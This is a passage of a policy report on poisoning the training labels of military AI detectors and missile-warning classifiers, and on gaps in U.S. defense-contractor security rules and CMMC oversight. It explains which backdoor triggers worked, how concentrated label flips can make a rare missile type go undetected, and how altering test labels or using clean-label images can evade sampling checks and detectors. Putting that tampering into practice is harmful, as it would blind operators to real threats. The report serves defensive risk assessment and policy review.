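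Dunnett and colleagues got much more reliable results by altering the training process as well as the data. An intruder at a contractor would need write access to both the training code and the labels to do this.

*CIS-BA* (2025), by contrast, used an ordinary scene as the trigger: a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack on YOLOv3 worked consistently once such scenes made up more than 0.9 percent of the training samples, and the detector continued to perform normally on other images. This result comes from one test video. The choice of detector can't explain the difference from TNO's result, because TNO attacked YOLOv3 as well. A detector that already recognizes people and umbrellas may learn a link between them more easily than it learns an unfamiliar patch.

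There is less evidence for heat sensors. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) includes a thermal image in which a backdoored detector misses a person but still finds a dog. The attackers planted the backdoor by training a small set of extra inputs to the model, so the example shows that a detector can have such a fault in thermal images, but not that editing stored labels could cause one.

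### General damage and targeted errors

Experiments with ordinary labeling mistakes give some idea of how much general damage a model can tolerate. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) added four kinds of mistakes to the labels in ten datasets of overhead images: shifted positions, coarse shapes, loose outlines and missing objects. They trained models on the altered labels and tested them against correct ones. In the harsher of the two main settings, the altered labels scored 0.70 for overlap with the correct labels, where 1 is a perfect match. On aerial images of France, their figures imply that the models' accuracy, measured by the same kind of overlap score, fell by only about 4.7 percentage points on average.

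At equal label quality, shifting labels by random distances did the least harm on all nine datasets where the team compared the error types. They left out random errors in single pixels because earlier work had found that these harm models less than errors with a pattern. In four of five comparisons, training on real maps or other existing products that contained mistakes reduced accuracy more than training on simulated errors of roughly similar severity.

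These results suggest that an attacker would have to corrupt a large share of an imagery model's labels to make it much worse overall. Banerjee and Aarne call such attacks "sabotage" and consider them relatively easy to detect by monitoring performance. They use "subversion" for planted behaviors such as backdoors.

Overall accuracy can fail to reveal planted behaviors. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAGE* that a targeted attack may aim to change the answer for a single input, which hardly affects an average over thousands. A backdoor affects many possible inputs, but only those containing its trigger, which are absent from an ordinary test set.

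Simple arithmetic shows why a few altered labels can do much more damage when they are concentrated. Suppose a classifier cannot tell a group of tracks apart. The loss function that developers most often use for classification then trains it to give each track in the group a launch probability equal to the share of the group labeled "launch." If an attacker changes the labels on a fraction a of the real launches, a track that should have received probability p instead receives

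(1 − a) × p.

Flipping eight labels at random among 83 launches gives a ≈ 0.10. A track that should have received a probability of 0.95 then receives about 0.86, and a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 still reports it as a launch. If the eight launches instead all involve one type of missile, the set holds only ten examples of that type, and the model can distinguish it from other missiles, then a is 0.8. The probability falls to 0.19, and the classifier misses the launch.

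In practice, the resemblance to other missiles would raise the probability again. Developers could also set the cutoff at 0.1 so that the classifier still reports the launch, but it would then pass more false tracks to operators. None of the published experiments tests such a small set of launches, so they don't show whether eight labels would be enough.

### Checking a sample of the data

A contractor that suspects tampering could have experts recheck a random sample of its labels, much as labeling companies do for quality. Suppose that 250 labels in a set of 100,000 images are false because an intruder altered them. The number matches the documents in Souly's experiment only for illustration. The chance that a random sample of 500 images includes at least one altered label is

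1 − (1 − 0.0025)^500 ≈ 71 percent.

Raising this chance to 95 percent would take a sample of about 1,200 images. Banerjee and Aarne warn that sampling becomes less effective as datasets grow. If the same 250 labels were in a set of a million images, a sample of 500 would have only about a 12 percent chance of including at least one of them.

An altered label can look like an ordinary mistake, so finding one does not reveal the tampering. If annotators get 3 percent of the labels wrong, the 500 images will contain about 15 ordinary mistakes and, on average, 1.25 altered labels. The number of ordinary mistakes typically varies by about four from one sample to the next, so one extra error would not stand out. The contractor would have to recheck about 18,600 images for the expected number of altered labels to reach twice the typical variation in ordinary mistakes, and it would need to know its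 normal error rate precisely.

The rate of accidental errors can also be far above 3 percent. In one comparison by Saif and colleagues, a coarse national land-cover map differed from a more detailed one on 42 percent of the image area. That figure reflects differences between maps rather than mistakes by trained annotators, but a contractor that took its labels from the coarse map would have little hope of detecting 250 malicious changes from the total number of errors.

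The pattern of errors across classes is a better clue to tampering than the total number. If the 100,000 images were divided evenly among 50 classes and all 250 altered labels wrongly assigned images to the same class, a reviewer who checked 100 images from each class would find about 15 mistakes in that class and about three in most others. This would take 5,000 checks, which is a lot but far fewer than 18,600. A careless annotator could produce the same pattern, so the company would still need account records to identify who made the changes.

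Sampling is a poor way to detect tampering with rare events. If an intruder relabels eight launches as false tracks, checking every track labeled "launch" will find none of the eight. A random check of 500 tracks would have only about a 4 percent chance of including any of them. To find them, the contractor would have to compare the dataset with an independent record of launches.

Reviewers may also miss altered examples that they inspect. In a clean-label attack, the attacker slightly changes an image and leaves its correct label alone. Han and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 kinds of attack and missed over 86 percent of the clean-label ones. If all 250 altered images were clean-label and reviewers recognized 14 percent of those they saw, the chance of finding any in a sample of 500 would fall from 71 percent to about 16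 percent.

Software can help find poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a method by Han and colleagues found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test without a trigger, while discarding less than 2 percent of the training data. The method compares each image with a small group that experts have already confirmed as clean or poisoned. A contractor that has never found a poisoned image would have no confirmed examples to start from, so the method suits cleanup after an investigation better than the first search.

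TNO's detector, also called AutoDetect, needs only clean examples. When half of the test images had a patch, it gave a patched military image a higher suspicion score than a clean one about 94 percent of the time. On another dataset, it classified 95 percent of the images correctly. In a set of 100,000 images with 250 altered, a detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean images and missed 5 percent of altered ones would flag about 5,200, and about 1 in 22 of those would be altered. Reviewing 5,200 images is still easier than reviewing them all. But the tool searches for unusual patches, so it cannot detect a false label on an untouched image, and it is poor at detecting very small patches.

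Methods for finding false labels in overhead images are less mature. *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking in Remote Sensing* (2026) notes that researchers had no standard test for comparing ways to find wrong labels in images labeled with outlines of objects. It proposes one based on ranking training examples by how wrong their labels are. Many existing methods need clean validation data, which a contractor may not have after an intrusion.

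### When the intruder can also alter the test set

Liezenga and colleagues expect a correctly labeled test set to expose heavy mislabeling. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 images in a test set show a particular missile launcher, and a poisoned detector misses the launcher in 40 of them. If the detector gets everything else right, its overall accuracy is still 96 percent, but a tester who checks the launcher separately will see that the detector found it in only 20 percent of the images that show it.

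If the intruder can also edit the test labels, the scores may no longer show the problem. Once the intruder removes the launcher label from those 40 images, the detector's output matches every label, and it appears to find all 10 launchers that are still labeled. Only someone who kept a separate count could notice that the number of labeled launchers had dropped from 50 to 10.

Developers usually hold back a third group of images, the validation set, to decide when to stop training and which version of the model to keep. Saif and colleagues put errors into the validation labels too, because a project with poor training labels rarely has clean validation labels. An intruder who altered both sets in the same way could lead the developer to keep the version that best reproduced the false labels.

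An attacker with a backdoor gains much less from changing the test set, because the model already performs well on ordinary test images, which don't contain the trigger. The attacker might still want to alter the images that defenders use as clean references. Han and colleagues cite one detection method that uses 100 reference images and does worse than random guessing if even one is poisoned.

A test set therefore gives good protection against targeted mislabeling only if the intruder could not reach it. The Space Force could test the launch classifier on recent launches that it had identified by radar and never given to the contractor. This test would also catch some errors in the original labels. But these launches would include few examples of any rare missile and would be unlikely to contain a trigger that an enemy was saving for a war.

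### Inspecting a finished model

The government may receive a trained model without its training data. Researchers have developed ways to check such a model for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. The method in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) needs a small set of clean images and the number of objects of each class in the training data. The paper calls this requirement realistic because TrojAI, a program run by the intelligence community's research agency IARPA, supplies similar information with the models it gives researchers to inspect.

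A defense agency could require contractors to deliver these counts with each model. But if an intruder had relabeled part of the training set, the counts would include the false labels. The agency would also need clean images from somewhere the intruder could not reach.

Published detection rates may overstate how often defenses would catch a careful attack. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes tests on image classifiers poisoned with just enough altered examples for the attack to succeed about 90 percent of the time. These backdoors were substantially harder to detect than those in the papers that introduced the defenses, which used much more poisoned data. A spy who wanted to stay hidden would therefore have reason to alter as little as possible.

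A clean result from such an inspection is therefore useful evidence against a crude backdoor, but weaker against a subtle one. The inspection also may not reveal targeted mislabeling, because a model that misses one type of missile under all conditions has no trigger to find.

### DARPA's SABER program

Most of these experiments used public images or simulated signals, and the researchers could inspect the data and the models freely. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) notes that earlier demonstrations of attacks on AI took place mostly in laboratories where researchers had complete control over the data. Its program Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) aims to find out whether such attacks work in more realistic conditions.

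According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and the risks to AI on the battlefield are still largely unknown. The program is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and to test autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could field within one to three years. The attacks that concern DARPA include data poisoning, physical patches that fool a model, and theft of the model. In its call for proposals, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, DARPA asked for tools the red team could use for these assessments.

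SABER focuses on discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect things, rather than on language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Its results should therefore be more relevant to drone imagery than Souly's experiment is. DARPA also told bidders that tampering with the system a model runs on would count as a valid attack. A successful SABER attack might therefore not involve altered training data, so anyone using the results to judge the risk of poisoning will need to know which method the red team used.

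AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes a four-month planning stage followed by a nine-month stage with four exercises. The exercises will set baselines for the attacking and defending teams and include repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for the program, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Lockheed Martin is also taking part, the magazine reported a month later in *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). BAE also belongs to the team that labels images for NGA, so it should know how annotators work. But an outside group would be a more independent judge of any model trained on those labels.

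DARPA's program page gives no results. If the planning stage began when the companies received their contracts in early 2026, the first set of exercises would end around spring 2027. The exercises could show whether a real vehicle's detector learns a planted fault and whether military testers notice it. They would be less informative about missile warning, which is outside the program's stated focus on ground and air vehicles. Testing a finished vehicle also would not by itself show whether a foreign service could have reached the contractor's training data.

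## What the contractor security rules require

The security rules in a defense company's contracts partly determine how easily an intruder could alter its training data. For unclassified systems, those rules are meant mainly to prevent theft. Many of the measures they require also hinder tampering, but the standard that most of them come from omits the main control for detecting unauthorized changes to stored data.

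### Two contract clauses

The basic safeguarding clause comes from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the purchasing rules for most federal agencies. Its 15 requirements include verifying each user's identity before granting access and limiting what each user can do. Under FAR Subpart 4.19, contracting officers include the clause when a contractor's or subcontractor's system may hold federal contract information (FCI), unless they are buying commercial off-the-shelf items. Many contractors know the clause as FAR 52.204-21, but new solicitations have used the number 52.240-93 since February 2026, according to the legal blog MSLaw.

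Contractors with more sensitive unclassified data must also follow DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR. Its official text, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), covers tampering as well as theft. It defines "adequate security" as protection in proportion to the likelihood and consequences of loss, misuse, or unauthorized access to or modification of information, and its definition of "compromise" includes both disclosure of data and unauthorized changes to it. The clause protects technical information that has a military or space use and is subject to distribution restrictions. Its examples of technical information include data sets, so a contractor's unclassified missile tracks could qualify.

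A contractor must report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it, and must review its systems for compromised data, computers and user accounts. An incident includes any potentially harmful effect on the data, so a contractor must report an intrusion into a server that holds protected labels even if it can't tell whether the intruders changed any. It must also send any malware it isolates to the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, and keep complete copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days after reporting so that the Pentagon can decide whether to examine them.

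These duties would preserve useful evidence of tampering, but they begin only when the contractor discovers the incident. If the contractor discovers it months after the break-in, as apparently happened in CISA's 2022 case, investigators would still need an older copy of the labels to see what had changed. The 90-day preservation period could also end too soon. A contractor that reported an intrusion on March 4 could delete its system images on June 2, perhaps months before it next retrained a model on the affected data.

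Clause 7012 makes the security requirements in NIST SP 800-171 the minimum for systems a contractor runs for itself. It also requires further measures when the contractor reasonably determines that they may be necessary. A company that knows how badly a few false labels could damage a launch classifier might therefore have to do more than the minimum. But the clause does not list integrity checks among the further measures, and a company that has never considered data poisoning is unlikely to add them.

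### The 110 requirements and the three CMMC levels

The Pentagon still enforces Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, according to its *About CMMC*, although the wording of Clause 7012 alone would point to Revision 3 for solicitations issued since May 2024. The clause refers to the version in effect when the government issues a solicitation, unless the contracting officer authorizes another.

CMMC checks contractors against these existing requirements. Level 1 covers FCI and includes the 15 requirements in the basic safeguarding clause, according to DoD's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Model Overview* (2024). Level 2 covers CUI and includes the 110 requirements in Revision 2. Level 3 adds 24 requirements from SP 800-172, a supplement for protecting CUI that skilled and persistent attackers are likely to want.

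CMMC Levels 1 and 2 add no security requirements beyond those in the clause and the standard, according to a passage of the final CMMC rule quoted in McDermott's *CMMC Level 2*. If SP 800-171 does not require a check for altered labels, passing a Level 2 assessment is no evidence that a contractor performs one. Level 3 currently has little effect because the Pentagon suspended the program's second phase in July 2026 and CMMC may require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 for now.

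### What NIST left out

CSF Tools' *NIST Special Publication 800-171* reproduces Revision 2's stated purpose, which is to recommend requirements for "protecting the confidentiality of CUI." NIST derived the requirements from SP 800-53, its much larger catalogue of security controls for federal systems. It started with the baseline set of controls for systems where a breach would do moderate harm, then removed controls for several reasons, one of which was that a control did not directly relate to confidentiality.

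That reason explains the removal of SI-7, the control on "software, firmware, and information integrity." SI-7 requires an organization to use tools that detect unauthorized changes to the software and information it selects. A contractor could apply it to a launch classifier by hashing the approved label table and checking the hash before each training run. *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations*, Revision 1 (Ross, Viscuso and colleagues, 2016), lists SI-7 in its appendix as left out, along with two additions to the control, one on integrity checks and the other on linking the detection of changes to incident response.

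Ross and colleagues kept only five of the 21 entries that the appendix lists for the catalogue's system and information integrity family. These five cover fixing software flaws, blocking malicious code, monitoring systems and their network traffic, and responding to security alerts. They protect the computers that hold the data but do not require checks of the data itself. NIST withdrew Revision 1 in 2021 in favor of Revision 2, which has the same purpose and covers the same subjects in its integrity family.

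NIST also removed SI-10, which covers validating information as it enters a system. SI-10 would help less against poisoning than SI-7. Validation can catch a malformed record, such as a missile track with an impossible speed, but it would miss a launch mislabeled "wildfire" because "wildfire" is a valid label.

SP 800-171 requires contractors to protect only the confidentiality of stored CUI, while the matching control in SP 800-53 lets an organization select confidentiality, integrity or both. A contractor can meet the SP 800-171 requirement by encrypting its disks. Encryption protects the files if somebody steals a drive, but an intruder who logs in as an annotator sees the files decrypted and can save changes to them.

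The gap is wider for backups. SP 800-53 requires organizations to make backups and to protect their confidentiality, integrity and availability. Revision 2 requires contractors to protect the confidentiality of backups, but does not require them to make any. The appendix to Revision 1 helps explain the difference. Of 22 entries on contingency planning, Ross and colleagues kept only the one on system backup. They dropped the related entry on testing backups for reliability and integrity.

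Most contractors presumably keep backups anyway, since a disk failure or ransomware could otherwise ruin them. Revision 2 also requires them to be able to recover from incidents, but a company could meet all 110 requirements and still have no copy of its labels from before an intrusion.

NIST made this choice because the federal program for CUI sets a common minimum level of protection against disclosure. Ross and colleagues warned readers not to treat the removal of a control as an endorsement of doing without it. They wrote that integrity remains a high priority and strongly advised organizations to review the complete list of controls in the appendix. This advice is sound, but a contractor that follows it takes on costs that a competitor can avoid, and a CMMC assessor will not check whether it did.

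### Revision 3 and the enhanced requirements

Moving to Revision 3 of *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) would not by itself close the gap. The revision's stated purpose is still to protect confidentiality, and it again excludes controls not directly related to confidentiality. It omits the contingency planning family in the SP 800-53 catalogue because that family addresses availability. Contractors can see what the standard omits in NIST's *CUI Overlay*, which compares it with SP 800-53 item by item.

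Some of the changes in Revision 3 would still make tampering harder. Revision 2 requires contractors to disable accounts after a period of inactivity, which would miss an account that an intruder uses every week. Revision 3 separately requires them to disable accounts that no longer belong to anyone, which would cover the former employee's account in CISA's case. It also adds requirements on supply chain risk, which could lead a prime contractor to look more closely at the companies that label its data.

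SP 800-172 goes further, but the edition that CMMC uses concentrates on software and equipment. Level 3 requires contractors to verify the integrity of security-critical and essential software with cryptographic signatures or similar methods. It also requires a trusted repository for approved "system components," according to DoD. A contractor could reasonably apply these requirements to the program that prepares its training data, which would help against an attack like the one on SolarWinds' build server. But a table of labels is neither software nor, in the usual sense, a system component, so neither requirement would cover an intruder's changes to it.

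Other Level 3 requirements would make it harder to use a stolen password. Contractors must allow access only from devices they own or issue, and block unknown or badly configured equipment from connecting. An intruder with an annotator's login would also need control of one of the company's computers. These rules would be less useful against a North Korean IT worker hired by mistake, because the company would probably give that person an approved laptop.

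NIST replaced this edition of SP 800-172 in May 2026. The enhanced requirements now protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of CUI in critical programs and high-value assets, according to the abstract of *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross). That purpose is broad enough to cover training labels. But the Pentagon had not adopted the new edition into CMMC two days after its release, when the law firm Wiley published *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026). An agency that wanted the stronger protection sooner could write it into an individual contract.

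### Measures that hinder both theft and tampering

An intruder usually has to get into a network before altering anything on it, so many measures against theft also work against tampering. Revision 2 requires multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, for all network logins and any use of a privileged account, so a stolen password alone is not enough. Contractors must also give each account only the access its owner needs and divide duties so that one person acting alone can do less harm. A company that applied these rules to its labels might let annotators propose changes and require a supervisor to approve them.

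The logging requirements could help even after an intruder gets in. According to DoD, contractors must be able to trace actions to individual users and must protect their logs from unauthorized modification and deletion. The standard requires more protection against tampering for the logs than for the data. Protected logs are useful when investigators have no clean copy of the labels. However, contractors must keep logs only "to the extent needed" to investigate unauthorized activity, and a company could easily decide that it does not need a record of every edit to every label.

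The standard requires encryption during transmission to prevent disclosure, but widely used methods such as TLS, which protects web traffic, also detect changes to the data on the way. An outsider who intercepted labels between a supplier and a prime contractor would have trouble altering them unnoticed, though these methods do not protect the labels after they arrive.

The table sets the main requirements of Revision 2 against the five conditions.

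| Condition | Requirements that hinder it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder reaches the training data | Multifactor authentication, control over where CUI can flow, fixing of software flaws | An intruder who exploits an unknown flaw may not need to log in |
| The intruder can write to it | Least privilege, separation of duties, limits on what each user can do | A labeler's account needs write access |
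| The change enters the version used for training | Logs that identify who did what, protection of those logs | No required comparison with an approved copy |
| The model learns the change | None | No requirements on how developers train models |
| Testing misses it | None | No requirement to keep test data out of an intruder's reach |

An attack has to meet all five conditions, so the requirements could reduce the overall risk a good deal even though they bear mainly on the first two. In the opening section's hypothetical example, where each condition has a one-half chance of being met, about 3 attacks in 100 succeed. If strong access controls cut that chance to one-tenth for each of the first two conditions, only about 1 attack in 800 would succeed. The real reduction would be smaller if intruders often obtained administrator accounts, since one such account can meet both conditions.

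In CISA's case, the required multifactor authentication could have made the stolen administrator account harder to use, and the least-privilege rule should have prevented a service account for office machines from opening other people's mailboxes. Neither would necessarily have stopped the intruders who installed web shells through flaws in the mail server. Installing fixes promptly helps only once the software's maker has released them.

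A contractor can close much of the remaining gap on its own by using the hashes and signatures that NSA recommends, if someone first confirms the labels are right. A 2025 law also calls for security rules specific to military AI.

### Data outside the rules

Whether these requirements protect a training set depends first on whether the contractor recognizes it as CUI. The government generally marks CUI or identifies it in the contract, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2*. But clause 7012 also covers information that a contractor collects or develops while performing the contract, if it falls into a CUI category. A labeling company may therefore have to work out for itself which of the labels it creates are CUI. If it wrongly decides that some labels aren't, it could keep them on a server that no Level 2 assessment covers.

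Ross and Pillitteri explain that a contractor may also narrow the scope of the requirements by isolating its CUI in a separate part of its network and applying them only there. This is sensible for a small supplier, because a small isolated network is easier to defend than a whole company. It is riskier in a machine-learning project if the contractor leaves something that affects the model outside the isolated network. For example, a simulator that contains no CUI might sit on the office network but supply thousands of training examples to the protected one.

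The rules are less strict for "specialized assets," even when they handle CUI. Greenberg Traurig gives internet-connected devices and operational technology, such as factory control systems, as examples. A company must list these assets in its security plan and show them on its network diagram, but assessors do not check them against the Level 2 requirements. If the system that records a sensor's output during factory tests is a specialized asset, an intruder could alter the readings before they reach a protected server.

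Commercial data often falls outside the CUI rules. The definition of controlled technical information in clause 7012 excludes anything lawfully available to the public without restrictions, so a collection of public photographs of tanks would not qualify. If a contractor labels those photographs under a government contract, the labels would normally count at least as FCI and get the 15 basic protections, unless the government meant to publish them. A company that assembles the same dataset at its own expense, before it has any government contract, does not have to follow either clause. The Pentagon could later buy a model trained on that data, and the security requirements in that contract would come too late to prevent earlier tampering.

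Different requirements apply when a contractor operates a computer system on the government's behalf. Under Clause 7012, a separate clause governs cloud computing services, and the individual contract governs other systems. A labeling platform that a company runs for a defense agency might therefore have stricter or weaker integrity requirements than the company's own servers, depending on the contract.

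If a contractor instead uses an outside cloud service to store CUI for its own work, the service must meet requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, a federal security standard for cloud providers. FedRAMP draws on SP 800-53 and includes SI-7, so the provider must check its own systems for unauthorized changes. Those checks would not normally reveal a false label entered through the contractor's account, because the provider's systems would treat it as an ordinary edit.

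### Classified systems and missile-warning data

Clause 7012 and CMMC do not cover classified systems. Contractors that hold classified information must instead follow the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, a federal regulation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency authorizes most of the classified systems they run for the Pentagon. The main reference for choosing controls is an instruction from the interagency Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS, 2022). It is a companion to SP 800-53, so contractors start from the full catalogue in that publication instead of the shorter list in SP 800-171.

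The rules for classified information also give integrity more weight. DoD's *JSIG* (2016), a guide to securing the most restricted classified programs, describes government policy as safeguarding the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all classified information. A contractor with classified launch tracks is therefore more likely than one with CUI to have to check its data for unauthorized changes. The check is less certain to cover individual labels, because an organization applying SI-7 chooses which information to verify and might choose its operating systems and security settings but overlook a training table.

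For missile warning, the main risk under these rules is probably in the unclassified material used alongside the real tracks. A supplier might hold simulated launches, test software or a description of how the developer assigns labels. An error in a simulated launch could affect the finished classifier as much as an error in a real one. If the government has identified the supplier's material as CUI, the supplier has to meet the 110 requirements, which emphasize secrecy. If the material is only FCI, the supplier has to meet just 15.

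Such material may later move to a classified network for training. Security staff typically scan incoming files for malware and check that the transfer is allowed. Neither check would reveal that someone had relabeled a simulated launch as a gas flare. Once the file was inside, the classified system's integrity checks would protect the false label from changes. To catch the error, the developer would have to compare the labels with the simulator's original settings, which record what each run was meant to represent, using a copy the intruder could not have altered.

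## How compliance is checked, and the 2026 suspension of outside audits

Security requirements reduce the risk of tampering only at contractors that meet them. For most unclassified systems, the Pentagon relies on contractors to report whether they do. In July 2026, it suspended a plan to make many companies hire outside assessors starting that November. The suspension does not change the separate process for authorizing classified systems, so it matters less for real missile-warning tracks than for drone imagery, simulated launches and other material that may be unclassified.

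### Self-assessment and the reported score

A company that keeps only FCI on its systems assesses itself every year against the 15 basic requirements, according to the Department of War, the current administration's name for the Defense Department. A company with CUI assesses itself every three years against the 110 requirements in SP 800-171. Both enter their results in a Pentagon database, the Supplier Performance Risk System, and affirm every year that they still comply. A company with CUI may leave some requirements unmet at first if it meets them within 180 days, but a company with only FCI gets no grace period.

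A company that meets all 110 requirements scores 110, and it loses points for each one it misses, as The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) explains. There is no universal passing score, and the total does not show which requirements a company misses. Two labeling companies could have the same score even if one is careless about escorting visitors and the other lets several annotators share a login, which would make it much harder to find out who altered a label.

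Companies can also get the score wrong by accident. A companion guide from NIST breaks the 110 requirements into 320 objectives, and someone has to judge whether the company meets each one. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits CMMC's outside assessors, had to meet the same standard. It admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment it later paid for and the government assessment that followed. It also describes a conflict of interest for security staff, who may seem to be reporting their own failure when they report a gap to their managers.

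The Cyber AB has a stake in outside assessment, so its claim that self-assessment has "proven to be a failed methodology" needs more support than its own word. The admission that it assessed itself poorly is more persuasive because it reflects badly on the Cyber AB. If an organization dedicated to CMMC did this badly, a machine shop with one part-time IT employee will probably do no better.

### The ILC Dover settlement

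On November 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, whose contracts and subcontracts supported the Army, NASA and the Missile Defense Agency. The government alleged that between January 2018 and October 2024 the companies violated the False Claims Act by submitting claims for payment while knowing that they did not meet federal cybersecurity requirements. The companies did not admit liability, and the settlement does not establish that they broke the law.

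According to the government, outside consultants told ILC in November 2018 and again in September 2024 that its systems lacked dozens of the required controls. The government calculated that ILC would have scored −59 in 2018 and 21 in 2024, out of 110 for full compliance. The 2018 score is 169 points below the maximum, so some requirements must count for more than one point.

ILC reported different scores. The government alleged that ILC Astrospace had no current assessment in the Pentagon's database from November 2020 to October 2024, and that ILC Dover's submission did not follow the rules. For long periods the companies also allegedly lacked the security plans they needed to calculate a score. If the allegations are right, a Pentagon official could have discovered part of the problem without visiting the company, by looking for ILC Astrospace's entry in the database.

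A former ILC director of cybersecurity exposed the alleged failures by suing on the government's behalf, as the False Claims Act allows. The whistleblower will receive $2.35 million, about 18 percent of the settlement. Such awards give contractors' employees a strong reason to report false claims, but the lawsuits are slow. The settlement came almost six years after ILC Astrospace's alleged reporting failure began and two years after it ended. An intruder would have had plenty of time to exploit any weaknesses.

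The government did not identify a breach at ILC, and The Legal 500's account does not indicate that the companies held AI training data. From February 2023, ILC allegedly kept engineering, manufacturing and quality documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the required security standard. Quality documents could become training data, because a record that a part passed or failed inspection can serve as a label for software that inspects parts. But the case is mainly evidence of how long a missile-defense contractor allegedly went without required security, not of tampering.

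The missing plans would make an intrusion harder to investigate. A security plan describes a company's systems and their connections to other systems. Without one, investigators would have to work out which machines could write to a set of labels, perhaps after the company had replaced some of them.

The consultants' reports also show that an outside check protects the government only if the government sees the result. According to the government, outside experts found the weaknesses in 2018 and told the company, but the company did not fix them all and the Pentagon did not get an accurate score.

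### The planned outside assessments

CMMC was meant to supply that missing step. A company handling CUI would hire an accredited assessor, who would upload the results to a Pentagon system. Phase 1, which began on November 10, 2025, generally required only self-assessments. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements and Launches Review of Cybersecurity Certification* (2026) explains that Phase 2 would have required more contractors with CUI to get third-party certification starting November 10, 2026. In Phase 3, the government's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center would have assessed contractors with certain especially sensitive CUI at Level 3.

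Some companies did not wait to get certified. The Cyber AB counted about 2,000 contractors that earned third-party Level 2 certificates between early 2025 and August 2026. It also listed more than 110 assessment companies and more than 1,100 certified assessors.

Third-party assessors also have a conflict of interest, because the contractor chooses and pays them. An assessor known to be strict could lose customers to a more lenient one. The Cyber AB is supposed to prevent this by accrediting assessment companies and enforcing a code of conduct, but a Defense Department audit found lapses in accreditation. Mondaq's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks* reports that two companies received authorization without signing the code of conduct and a background agreement. Four others received it although nobody had confirmed that their quality-control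 leads held the necessary certifications.

These lapses make a certificate somewhat weaker evidence of security, since the Pentagon would have relied on accreditation to keep out poor assessors. They do not show that any assessor certified an insecure contractor.

The Pentagon simplified the program in 2024 after complaints that the first version was too complex. In March 2026, before the suspension, GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* urged the department to address external factors that could hinder the rollout.

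### The suspension and the review

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and its acquisition chief, Michael Duffey, issued separate memoranda that stopped the rollout at Phase 1. The memoranda put all later milestones "in abeyance until further notice," according to The National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). Duffey told contracting officers to remove third-party and Level 3 requirements from open solicitations, and to remove them from existing contracts before the next option period or at the next scheduled administrative change.

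A further memo on September 3 directed contracting officers to remove requirements for third-party assessment but keep the self-assessments, MeriTalk reports. Clause 7012, with its 110 requirements and 72-hour reporting rule, remained in force throughout the suspension, and the Pentagon said it would still carry out "select government-led assessments." Contractors therefore had the same legal duty to protect their labels, but the government became less likely to find out if they neglected it.

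Davies set up a task force to review the whole program within 60 days. It included senior officials from the Pentagon's acquisition, intelligence, information and legal offices, and from the Small Business Administration and the White House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Davies would not name the members but committed to publishing their report.

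The task force asked companies for advice on protecting federal data, resisting cyberattacks and cutting the cost of compliance. MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* (2026) notes that the task force was also interested in self-attestation and commercial security products. Companies had until August 14 to respond.

Davies said on September 9 that the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). They came to over 10,000 pages, and she said that people, not AI, were reading them. *CMMC Pause*, a post by the security company Hive Systems, gives a lower figure of 997, perhaps because it covers a different set of responses. Either number is about ten times the 97 respondents who commented on the proposed rule that put CMMC into contracts (Federal Register, 2025). Many companies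 seem to have taken notice only once the outside assessments were close.

Davies said that more than half of the respondents favored pausing the program and seeking some reform. This doesn't show that most companies want to end outside assessment. A company could support the pause because it wanted cheaper assessors or a later deadline, and companies that found the program costly had more reason to respond than those that had no trouble with it.

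The 60 days ended on September 11, two days after Davies said her staff were still reading. By October 27 the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to fix the program's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Phase 2 was still on hold on November 18, when a House Small Business subcommittee heard from small defense contractors. One of them, Lyndon Lattie of the five-person company SmartCert, said the task force had seen the most potential for savings in clearer marking of CUI. A 2025 law bases security rules for military AI partly on CMMC, so the program's future also affects AI directly.

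### Costs and the shortage of assessors

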